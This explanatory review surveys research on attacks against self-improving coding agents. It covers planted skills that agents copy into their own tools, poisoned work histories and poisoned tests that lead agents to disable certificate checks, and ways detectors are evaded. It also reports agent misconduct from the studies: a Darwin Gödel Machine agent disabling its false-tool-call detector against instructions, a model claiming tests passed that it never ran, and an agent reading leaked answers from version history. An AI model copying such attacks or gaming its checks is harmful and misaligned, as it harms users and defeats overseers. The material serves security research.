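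## Can planted code survive by being copied into the agent's own skills?

Deleting every bad copy is harder if the agent keeps writing new ones. Wu and colleagues put malicious skills into a library, had agents write new tools with access to it, and then removed the malicious skills. For one of the six models they tested, the share of tasks that produced a harmful tool roughly doubled after the removal.

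### How the experiment worked

The researchers connected a simple coding agent to a skill library that works like Voyager's. The library held 232 ordinary programs, for jobs such as parsing files and running tests, and eight planted skills. Each planted skill contained a working helper program, some harmful code, and a wrapper that made the harmful code look like a standard part that other tools should include. When it ran, the harmful code collected fake login credentials and sent them to a server on the same machine, so no real data leaked.

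The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. Wu and colleagues used the 153 whose descriptions mentioned the kinds of tools in the library. For each one, the harness fetched the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task and showed the agent their full source code. The agent then wrote and ran a new tool, which the harness saved as a skill.

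The agent could read the retrieved skills but couldn't call them, so the harmful code could run only if the agent copied it into a tool of its own. In a control, the library contained the same eight helper programs without the wrapper or the harmful code.

### How often the agents copied the code

All six models did it, some about twice as often as others:

| Model | Tasks that produced a copy | Control |
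|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma4 | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 20.3% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax | 20.3% | 2.0% |

The researchers counted a new tool as a copy if it reproduced part of the wrapper's structure. The control contained no harmful code, so its figures show how often harmless code also matched.

A copy requires the harness to retrieve a planted skill and the model to reproduce it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the harness retrieved at least one planted skill on 78.4% of tasks, and the model copied from it on 53.3% of those:

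0.784 × 0.533 ≈ 0.418

The model saw a planted skill on 120 of the 153 tasks and wrote 64 new malicious skills. Nearly all the copies worked, since the copied code ran and contacted the server on 62 tasks.

The search compares descriptions without using the model, so the 78.4% is the same for all six models. The models differ in how often they copy the planted code. GPT-OSS copied it on about 26% of the tasks where it was given a planted skill, which produced 31 new malicious skills.

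Most of this copying depended on the wrapper. When Wu and colleagues removed it but left the harmful code in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell to 11.1%. They conclude that the weakness comes from how these agents learn from examples, and that an attacker's wording only makes it worse. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The test covered only one model, and its rate was higher, at 13.7%, in the control, where there was nothing harmful to copy. Unless the two tests counted copies differently, harmless matches could account for much of the 11.1%.

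The choice of tasks also raised the main figures. Across all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. But even a single planted skill led to copies on 19.6% of the 153 tasks.

An attacker can also tailor the descriptions to one type of task. Qwen3 then produced copies on 86.7% of tasks about a particular testing tool, but there were only 15 such tasks, and the control rate on them was already 46.7%.

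### After the planted skills are gone

To test persistence, Wu and colleagues ran the agents for six rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and the researchers then replaced half of the library's ordinary skills with ones the agent had just written. After the first round, they also removed the eight planted skills, as a registry would after discovering an attack.

By the last round, Qwen3 was producing harmful tools on 68% of tasks, and all of them descended from its own earlier copies of the planted skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied those skills more often than any other model, but its rate of producing harmful tools dropped almost to zero.

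The branching formula, ρ = c × q × φ, should explain the difference. The researchers measured the chance of copying (c), the retrievals per round (q) and the share of new skills kept (φ) in the initial round:

| Model | c | q | φ | Predicted ρ | Last round's rate compared with the initial one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.97 times |
| Gemma4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.19 times |
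| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.92 times |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.50 times |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.03 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.02 times |

Every predicted value is above 1, so the harmful code should have spread with all six models. It grew with only two.

The researchers overestimated q because they measured it by adding each bad skill to the original library on its own and counting how many tasks would retrieve it. The average for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies was 12.3. In the later rounds, the harness chose from a library that also contained everything else, including the many harmless tools that the model had written. It had 765 chances to retrieve a bad copy (153 tasks in each of five rounds) and never retrieved one. The real q was therefore zero, and so was ρ, regardless of how likely the model was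 to copy. The same thing happened with MiniMax.

Wu and colleagues trace this to the kind of tool each model writes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote tools that closely fitted one task but few others, while Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general helpers that kept matching new tasks. They have not yet established which skills took the places that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies would have filled.

The formula also overestimates growth when the code does spread. A ρ of 7.33 would multiply Qwen3's bad skills more than 20,000-fold in five rounds, but the library holds only about 240 skills. The formula is still useful for showing that the spread depends on both copying and retrieval, so a defender can end it by stopping either one.

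For the four models whose copies came up again, the agents copied their own bad skills at least as readily as the planted originals. With three of those models, they did so 34% to 44% more often. By contrast, the owl preference that Vo and colleagues passed between models weakened over the generations.

### Why screening submissions isn't enough

A registry can check each skill that an outsider submits. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about the limits of this. Suppose a defence looks only at the submitted skills and at the names of the skills an agent calls. If a planted skill gets past it and into the agent's prompt, the model sees exactly what it would have seen with no defence at all, so it is just as likely to copy the code. This gives a minimum for the share of tasks that produce a copy:

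share of tasks with a copy ≥ (chance that a planted skill reaches the prompt) × (chance that the model then copies it)

For example, if screening halved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retrieval rate to 39.2%, the model would still copy on 53.3% of those tasks, or about 21% of all tasks. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. Screening can still help, since a check that caught every planted skill would prevent all the copying, but it can't do anything about the copies once a planted skill gets in.

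Scanners that read the agent's own skills fall outside the theorem, since they can see the copies. The researchers ran their four detectors on the planted skills as well as on the copies:

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Ordinary library skills wrongly flagged | Agents' copies caught | Agents' clean skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
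| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the harmful code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Classifier for unsafe content | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Classifier for hidden instructions | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The list contained the name of every planted skill but missed all 275 copies because the agents had given them new names. A one-line change to how the harmful code sent its data defeated the code scanner. The classifier for hidden instructions caught every planted skill, but it also flagged nearly half of the ordinary ones, so few registries could use it.

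Newer scanners are much better. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six designed for skills. The best overall missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, but no public hub had adopted it. The best scanner that hubs do use missed 4.9% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones.

Those miss rates are low, but an attacker can submit more than one skill. If eight different malicious skills each had an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.93⁸, or about 44%. The study used skills from existing collections, so it doesn't show how well these scanners would recognise copies that an agent has rewritten.

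The timing of a check also matters. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that examined each new tool just before the harness saved it. The filter kept every copy out of the library, but the agent had already run its tool by then, and on 49 of the 153 tasks the fake credentials had reached the server.

### Telling the agent not to copy

The researchers' own defence, which they call a counter-prompt, works earlier in the process. It is a short instruction in the agent's system prompt, warning that retrieved code may present unnecessary parts as compulsory and telling the agent to write only what the task needs.

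With this instruction, no model produced copies on more than 1.3% of the 153 tasks, and none of the harmful code contacted the server. The instruction also remained effective over five rounds and when the harmful code did something else, such as encrypting files. The worst result was one copy in the 15 tasks about the testing tool.

The instruction seemed to interfere little with the agents' work. They submitted a solution about as often as before, although Wu and colleagues measured only whether the agent finished within its 15 steps, not whether the solution was right. The instruction also reduced some models' reuse of harmless code, by up to 11.7 percentage points. Reusing good code is the purpose of a skill library, so this reduction could matter over a longer period.

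A general warning to be careful hardly helped. With two such warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still produced copies on 30.1% and 31.4% of tasks, so the instruction has to describe what the agent should refuse to copy. The instruction doesn't depend on the wrapper's exact wording. When the researchers rewrote the wrapper in five ways to get around it, the copying rate stayed at or below 1.3%.

These tests leave two important gaps. Wu and colleagues did not try an attacker who knows the counter-prompt's exact text and keeps adjusting the wrapper until something works. They also report no test of the counter-prompt on harmful code without a wrapper. The counter-prompt is mostly about the wrapper, so it might do less when an agent copies bad code simply because it looks like a good example. Where a trusted person can review skills, Wu and colleagues propose blocking retrieval of anything the agent writes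 until that person signs it.

### Would deployed agents do the same?

The experiment made copying easy. The agent had to write a new tool on every task, and it could always see the full text of five skills. Wu and colleagues repeated the attack in two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, and got similar rates. But they gave both agents the same five skills and the same request for a new tool, so the results don't show how often either agent would write a new tool unprompted.

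Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, writes skills unprompted, though not on every task. Nous Research's *work with skills* says that Hermes may offer to save its approach after solving a complex problem. Security Boulevard's *8 Self-Evolving Skills Hermes Agent Writes on Its Own* (2026) puts the threshold at five or more tool calls. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated online shop, Hermes wrote a skill for the shop in 17 of 24 long runs and reused 17 of the 18 resulting skills. Deployed agents therefore write far fewer skills than the agents in the experiment, but rely on the ones they write.

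Hermes also opens a skill's full text only on demand, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*. An agent can't copy code it never opens, so this should reduce the risk, but how much is unclear. In *mimeo* (2026), an agent with on-demand skills opened one in only 5 of 16 runs. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), where the system prompt told Hermes to load any skill that matched the task, it loaded one on at least 174 of 175 repeated tasks.

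As a rough illustration, if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had opened the planted skills in 5 of every 16 cases, its 41.8% rate would have been about 13%, and lower still if the agent had written tools on only some of the tasks.

Whether a copy survives also depends on how the agent clears out old skills. The experiment replaced skills at random, but Hermes archives skills unused for 90 days, according to Nous Research. That rule would eventually remove copies like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which never came up again, and keep copies like Qwen3's, which did.

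The experiment understates the danger in one respect, because it prevented agents from using the planted skills directly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, gave two commercial agents malicious skills to follow as written. Gemini CLI tried to carry out the harmful command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. An agent explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99% of all runs. So an attacker may not need copying to do harm at first, but copying makes the harm more likely to continue after the clean-up.

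### When the bad example is in the agent's work history

Some agents write skills from records of their past work instead of from other skills. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked two such research systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. They assumed an attacker could insert a false record into the agent's history, for instance through a pool of records that many users share, but couldn't touch the skill library.

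The researchers wrote 65 records in which a harmful action, such as sending private data to an outsider, looked like a normal part of the job. Each system turned these records into skills through its usual process. The researchers then asked a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether the records and the skills were malicious. With SkillX, the model flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills.

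Ying and colleagues call this whitewashing, since the process seems to hide the malicious intent. But part of the drop may be because SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 records, or about four from each. If the harmful action ended up in only one of the four, the judge was right to pass the other three. Anything2Skill offers a fairer comparison because it made roughly one skill from each record it used. The share flagged there still fell from 100% to 44.4%.

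Names and descriptions also misled the judge. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content, but only 10.0% when it also saw the harmless-sounding names and documentation. A reviewer who starts with the description may make the same mistake.

The skills also remained in use after the records were deleted. On ten of 25 test tasks, SkillX selected a skill that broke the rules. After Ying and colleagues deleted the false records, it still did so on eight. They report this as 80% persistence, but the figure is based on ten cases and measures only which skills the system selected. The agents didn't carry out the actions. The researchers suggest tracking which records each skill came from, so that anyone deleting a record can also find the skills made from it.

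*SkillJack* and *EVOMAL* show that harmful code or instructions can remain in something the agent wrote after the original is deleted. In *SkillJack*, the bad skills did not produce more bad skills.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, that an attacker needs only a small share of the history. They put three false records into batches of 30, and the unwanted behaviour ended up in the resulting skill in 546 of 600 trials on a system called SkillClaw and 369 of 600 on another, Trace2Skill. A single false record worked much less well, since these systems look for patterns that recur. The researchers had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks.

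An attacker may not even need to write the records. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplied only tasks, and the agent's own work on them became the bad example. This is harder, because the agent has to write the harmful rule into a skill, load that skill later and then follow it. A simple version of the attack succeeded 28.8% of the time on average and failed completely in three of eight set-ups. Lin and colleagues then built a version that did substantially better by identifying whether the writing, loading or following step had failed and revising the tasks accordingly.

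Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to ordinary use in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They combined four agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, with various methods of writing skills from past work. Each agent received a mix of harmful and harmless requests, then three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session. Half of the earlier requests were harmful, far more than most agents would meet, and all four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

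Mao and colleagues also tried checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when a later task retrieved them. In their tests on a fourth agent, OpenClaw, these checks cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

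## Can poisoned tests make an agent rebuild itself with a flaw?

Attackers can also target an agent's harness instead of its skills. Roesner and Kohno tried to introduce a security flaw into the harnesses of three self-modifying agents by supplying only the tests the agents used to measure their progress. They succeeded with two of the agents as published, and with the third only after changing one of its internal prompts.

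### How the three agents improve themselves

All three follow the same basic cycle. The agent attempts a set of programming problems, and an ordinary program scores its answers. The agent studies the record of its attempts, works out what went wrong and edits its own harness. The new version takes the tests too, and its score affects whether it produces further versions.

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even with a low score, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. Over 80 rounds, the best score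 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agent can't edit the prompt that tells it what kind of improvement to look for, which mattered for the attack.

SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), has a simpler rule, which is that the best version so far writes the next one. Robeyns and his co-authors define "best" with a formula:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

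The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. Suppose two versions each spend $2 and 150 seconds on a problem. The one that fails every test has a U of 0 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325, and the one that passes every test has a U of 0.825. The formula has no term for security, so a version that passes by unsafe means gets as much credit as one that passes safely.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. It divides the program into a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the code. Both are part of the same editable program, so the meta agent can also rewrite the instructions it follows for later edits. In the main experiments, the meta agent could not change the rule for choosing parents or the scoring method.

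### Tests that only insecure code can pass

Roesner and Kohno assume that an attacker publishes a new set of tests, or a doctored copy of a well-known one, and that someone uses it to improve an agent. The attacker writes the problems, the hidden tests and the scoring rule, but can't directly change the agent, its harness or its model.

Their main set has five short problems, each asking for a Python function that fetches something over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol most websites use. An HTTPS server proves its identity with a certificate, normally signed by an authority that browsers and programs trust. A self-signed certificate lacks that authority's signature, so Python refuses the connection by default. A programmer may reasonably turn off the check for a private test server. On the open internet, however, turning it off lets anyone who controls part of the network pose as the server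 and read or alter the data.

In the poisoned set, every test server used a self-signed certificate, so the agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check. The problems gave little hint of this. The clean set was identical except that its servers had trusted certificates.

The researchers had first hoped to use stealthier tests, which contained flawed code but didn't require it. Those tests had less effect than ones the agent could pass only with the flaw.

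After several generations of evolution, the researchers gave the agents ten ordinary problems that neither required nor suggested switching off the check. Each agent produced 30 solutions, three for each problem.

### What the evolved agents wrote

The experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b. Each figure in the table comes from a separate run of evolution:

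| System | Model | Flawed solutions after poisoned tests | Flawed solutions after clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | No run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
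| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 | No run |

For each run, the researchers tested the highest-scoring agent that still had the relevant tool or instruction. In every successful run, this was also the agent a user would have received at the end.

The 30 solutions in a run all come from one evolved agent, so they show how consistently that agent writes the flaw. Counting successful runs is a better way to estimate how often the attack works. It worked in all five runs on the unaltered systems, which is a strong result but a small sample.

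In SICA and Hyperagents, the agent added the flaw to its own harness as a written instruction. This happened within three generations in the Hyperagents runs and within two in the SICA runs with Qwen3.5-397B. Some of the instructions sounded reasonable, and a person who read only those could easily have underestimated the harm. One that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for SICA called for a way to disable the check "when needed", but Sonnet 4.5 then disabled it in every solution. Qwen3.5-397B switched off the check on a problem where the server had a valid certificate, and said that self-signed certificates required this.

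The flaw also appeared in code that was mainly about something else. The researchers set five more problems, such as installing a package or finding a user's profile picture, in which fetching a web address was a minor step. The evolved agents using Sonnet 4.5 left out the check in all 15 solutions per run, even when the only mention of HTTPS was in the address itself. Under that condition, those using Qwen3.5-397B left it out in 10 to 14 of 15. The original agents never left it out.

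### Why the Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to attack

In the published Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent has instructions to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular problems. In early trials, Roesner and Kohno never saw the agent produce the kind of tool their attack needed, so they removed those instructions and encouraged it to write tools that insert ready-made code into its solutions. An attacker who controls only the tests couldn't make these changes, so the results for the altered system don't show that the published one is vulnerable.

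The system's developers had included the original guidance partly to stop agents from specialising too much in the tests, not as a security measure. It helped here because the attack depends on the agent turning a quirk of the tests into a general habit.

Even with the altered prompt, the flaw could take effect only if the agent wrote an unsafe tool and then used it. Qwen3.5-397B did both, calling its tools for 59 of the 60 solutions across its two poisoned runs. Gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that was unsafe by default in one of its two runs, but never called it.

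Sonnet 4.5 wrote safer tools. One searched for the right certificate authorities, and another left certificate checking on unless asked to disable it. The agents with these tools passed only 20% and 40% of the poisoned tests, whereas the compromised Sonnet 4.5 agents in SICA and Hyperagents passed them all.

The form of the edit may explain why the same model behaved so differently. A model can ignore a tool, but SICA and Hyperagents put the bad instruction directly into the prompt. This explanation is tentative because the systems also differ in other ways and Sonnet 4.5 had only five poisoned runs across all three.

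### Other flaws spread less reliably

Roesner and Kohno also tested the attack with a different flaw, using JSON web tokens. Websites use these tokens for purposes such as showing that a user has logged in. Each token carries a signature, and a server that doesn't check it will accept a forgery. The poisoned tests supplied the wrong keys, so an agent could read the tokens only by skipping the signature check.

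The researchers ran this attack once on each system and then gave the agents 16 ordinary problems, three times each. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B skipped the check in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 in 35, and SICA with Qwen3.5-397B in 15. The original agents never skipped it.

These agents had learned a narrower habit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool skipped the check if the task contained a word like "read" but kept it if the task contained a word like "verify". All three agents wrote safe code on two further problems, which asked for functions named authenticate_user and verify_request. Such names gave less protection against the certificate flaw. Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 still switched off the certificate check when writing a function called secure_fetch.

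The researchers also tried to plant a backdoor of their own design, which is closer to what Thompson's compiler did. A function that was supposed to return one record instead returned the entire collection if a request contained the word "export". None of the evolved agents reproduced this backdoor on new problems when the tests only included it. When the tests required it, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B put it into 12 of 30 solutions in one run and none in the other.

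SICA and Hyperagents were each run once with the required backdoor. Both agents correctly diagnosed why they were failing the tests, but neither turned the backdoor into a general rule in the four generations of its run.

This suggests that poisoned tests are better at getting a model to adopt a common insecure practice than at inserting a secret chosen by the attacker. Models are trained on plenty of code that switches off certificate checks, which is sometimes appropriate. The poisoned tests also depend on the model writing the safe version by default. If it already writes the flaw, it passes them at the start, so they don't prompt it to change its harness.

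### Removing the flaw by further evolution

A user who discovers the poisoned tests might replace them with good ones and let the agent continue to improve. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one compromised agent from each system, using four different sets of tests. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary problems were still flawed afterwards:

| Tests used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered (Qwen3.5-397B) | SICA (Qwen3.5-397B) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
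|---|---|---|---|
| Same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of those tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security benchmark, plus a certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Code without the certificate check can still connect to a server with a valid certificate, so the compromised agents passed all the clean tests.

The general security benchmark was CWEval, which tests whether code is both correct and secure. It had no task about certificates, so the researchers added one in the same style. It asked for a function that fetches data from an address supplied later, without mentioning HTTPS or security. With so few cues, the agent often didn't use the flawed tool or instruction, and it passed the task about half the time. SICA's agent scored perfectly on this benchmark but still wrote flawed code for all 30 ordinary problems.

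The last set of tests imitated the wording of the poisoned tests but penalised the flaw. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA rewrote it so that the agent would check certificates by default and skip the check only for tasks that explicitly involved self-signed ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained a second tool that wrote safe code, but it kept the old tool and sometimes used it. To write such tests, a defender has to know what the flaw is and what kind of task triggers it.

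Robeyns and colleagues had proposed adding safety tests to SICA's benchmarks, so that each version would have to pass them before writing the next. The CWEval result shows how easily an agent could pass such tests with the flaw intact. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a related problem with evolving harnesses for security: gains on the tests used during evolution carry over only partly to different tests.

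Letting the agent evolve for longer may not help either. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents with no attacker. They found bad edits from the first ten rounds still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 rounds.

### AI reviewers under pressure to raise the score

SICA's review committee, three AI judges with different prompts, sees every change before the agent makes it. In Roesner and Kohno's runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three supported switching off certificate checks everywhere. They raised objections about complexity and testing but not security.

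In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" while working on its harness and proposed limiting it to cases that needed it. The committee responded only by asking for simpler guidance. The unrestricted instruction remained in the final agent, which passed every poisoned test.

The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, also running on Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto any change that raised a security issue. In the first generation, it wrote that switching off the check appeared to weaken security, but it approved the change. Its stated reasons were that the change applied only in test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail there. Half of the agent's solutions to ordinary problems were then flawed.

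In the next generation, the reviewer objected that the proposal gave up security for a better score, and required the agent to try a verified connection first. All later solutions were safe. A single experiment doesn't show how often or how soon such a reviewer would make the right decision.

Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score. This would stop other reviewers from overruling a security objection, but it wouldn't have helped in the first generation, when the security reviewer voted to approve. The researchers didn't try hiding the test results from that reviewer, which might also help because its argument for approval relied partly on the risk of failing.

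Newer models may make better reviewers, particularly if they work outside the agent's own loop. Wang and colleagues planted bad edits in real harness changes, paired each with a harmless edit in the same place, and asked models to find the bad ones. Claude Opus 5 found 84.2% of them and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well. However, many of the bad edits tampered with how a system ran or scored its tests. An instruction to skip certificate checks could be harder to judge, because it does solve the problem that the tests set.

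### Larger test sets and newer models

Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security scanners to detect the certificate flaw in the evolved agents, since the agents' instructions and code openly disable certificate checks. The failed backdoor suggests that a stealthier flaw might be harder to spread.

The poison was also highly concentrated, as all five problems pushed the agent towards the same flaw. A real benchmark might contain hundreds of problems, and the researchers did not establish whether a few poisoned ones would have enough influence. They had also picked their main flaw after others failed in early trials, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed with an arbitrary flaw.

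A stronger model isn't necessarily safer. The weaker models that the researchers tried couldn't produce any useful edits in Hyperagents, so the attack couldn't work on them. Sonnet 4.5 produced useful edits, but in early trials it also found the hidden tests and reference solutions in the project's version history. Reading the flawed reference solutions made it more susceptible to the attack. The researchers fixed this leak before the main experiments.

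Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models. In the closest later work, Lin and colleagues mixed poisoned tasks with clean ones and tested agents running on Kimi-K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The attack still worked, and it generally grew stronger as they added more poisoned tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was harder to mislead than Kimi-K2.5, but the attack still often made it give wrong answers.

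That is some evidence that poisoned tasks can work even when mixed with clean ones, and that they can still work on a newer model. But the attack targeted skills, not the harness, and the bad rule took effect only when a task contained a particular trigger. The poisoned tasks also spelled out the unwanted behaviour in their instructions, whereas in the certificate tests the agent had to discover it by failing.

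## Do agents damage their own code when no attacker is present?

Agents often write insecure tools even when no attacker is present, and they sometimes change their own code in ways that raise a score without completing the task. There is much less evidence that a model has deliberately sabotaged its stored code.

An agent might leave out a certificate check because it used a common shortcut, because the check slowed its tests, or because it was deliberately creating a backdoor. The code would look the same in each case, so researchers have to work out the cause from how the agent came to write it.

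### Insecure tools and unintended side effects

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. To test for misevolution in tools, they wrote 25 cases, each built around a different type of security flaw, and gave the agent two similar tasks in each.

The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. In the second task, the agent could reuse the tool in a situation where a flaw would matter. For example, an archive can contain a file whose name directs it outside the chosen folder, and unless the tool rejects such names, the file might overwrite a system file. Some of these tasks involved hostile files, but nobody had tampered with the agent or its tools.

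Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had acted unsafely on the second task. It also judged whether the stored tool was flawed, or whether the tool was sound but the agent had used it without a necessary check:

| Model | Unsafe on the second task | Stored tool was flawed | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
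| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The average was 65.5%, and flawed tools account for about half of that. The figure of over 76% in Shao and colleagues' introduction is the worst model's result. Each case changes a model's rate by four percentage points, so most of the differences between models amount to only one or two cases. One of the tested models also served as the judge, and it was rated the safest.

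These models are now well out of date. The results also don't include agents that wrote new code for the second task, so they don't show whether storing tools is riskier than writing new code each time.

Inspecting the stored file wouldn't catch the cases where an agent used a sound tool unsafely. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that searched customer data for a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients. A reviewer might have been right to approve the tool for customer data.

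Later work found flaws even in tools meant to improve safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes agents that write their own guardrail tools, which check for unsafe actions. An AI judge checked new tools for ten types of vulnerability before any audit. On average, it found vulnerabilities in more than 20% of the tools written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The figure reached 50% for the tools GPT-4o wrote for tasks involving internet-connected devices. The agents reused existing tools more than half the time, so a flaw in one could affect many later tasks.

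Stored advice can cause damage too. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, even though the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. Telling the agent to treat them as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

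They also let a program called AFlow redesign an agent's workflow to score better on programming problems. The new workflow made three independent attempts and then chose among them. It contained no bad line of code for a reviewer to find, but the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The last step tended to choose the most detailed answer, even when the detail made it more dangerous.

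### Changes that raise the score without doing the job

Selection can also remove a working safeguard. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists this among the ways an agent's set of tools can become less safe over time. Under SICA's formula, for example, deleting a security check that takes 30 seconds per problem would raise U by 0.025, as much as passing another 5% of the agent's tests would.

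In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent got a perfect score by disabling the method used to detect its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool, so they had set the system to find a harness that would prevent this. In one case, the model reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

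To detect false tool calls, the harness put special markers in its record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks, each worth up to 2 points. It earned the first point for having no false calls, and could then earn a second if the model used tools every time the harness called it.

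Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. In its last edit, it replaced the markers with a different record format, against its instructions. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer detect them. A comment in the new code calls the edit a switch to a structured format, so a reviewer who didn't know about the detector could easily have taken it for routine tidying.

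Agent 96 made real progress, partly by removing false tool calls from the model's output, but it scored only 1.67. The agent that broke the detector scored higher, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked it.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. It doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent. The system tries many edits and favours those that score well, so an edit that breaks the detector by accident gets the same reward as one that breaks it on purpose. However, the agent did ignore a direct instruction. Objective hacking was also more common when the researchers left the detector's code visible, which suggests that at least some agents used what they could read about how they were scored.

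This was a single side experiment with a model from 2024, but a later audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao also found bad edits in attacker-free runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents.

An agent can also distort the selection process without changing its own code. In Roesner and Kohno's early trials with Hyperagents, the system reset each problem's files to an early state but left the later version history in place, and Sonnet 4.5 found the answers there.

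Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem and agreed with the fix of removing the history from the agent's working environment. The older models in the original Hyperagents experiments may never have used the leak, so the leak doesn't necessarily undermine the published results.

Reading the answers does not directly harm the harness, but the inflated score could lead the system to keep a worse harness and build on it.

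### Have models sabotaged code on purpose?

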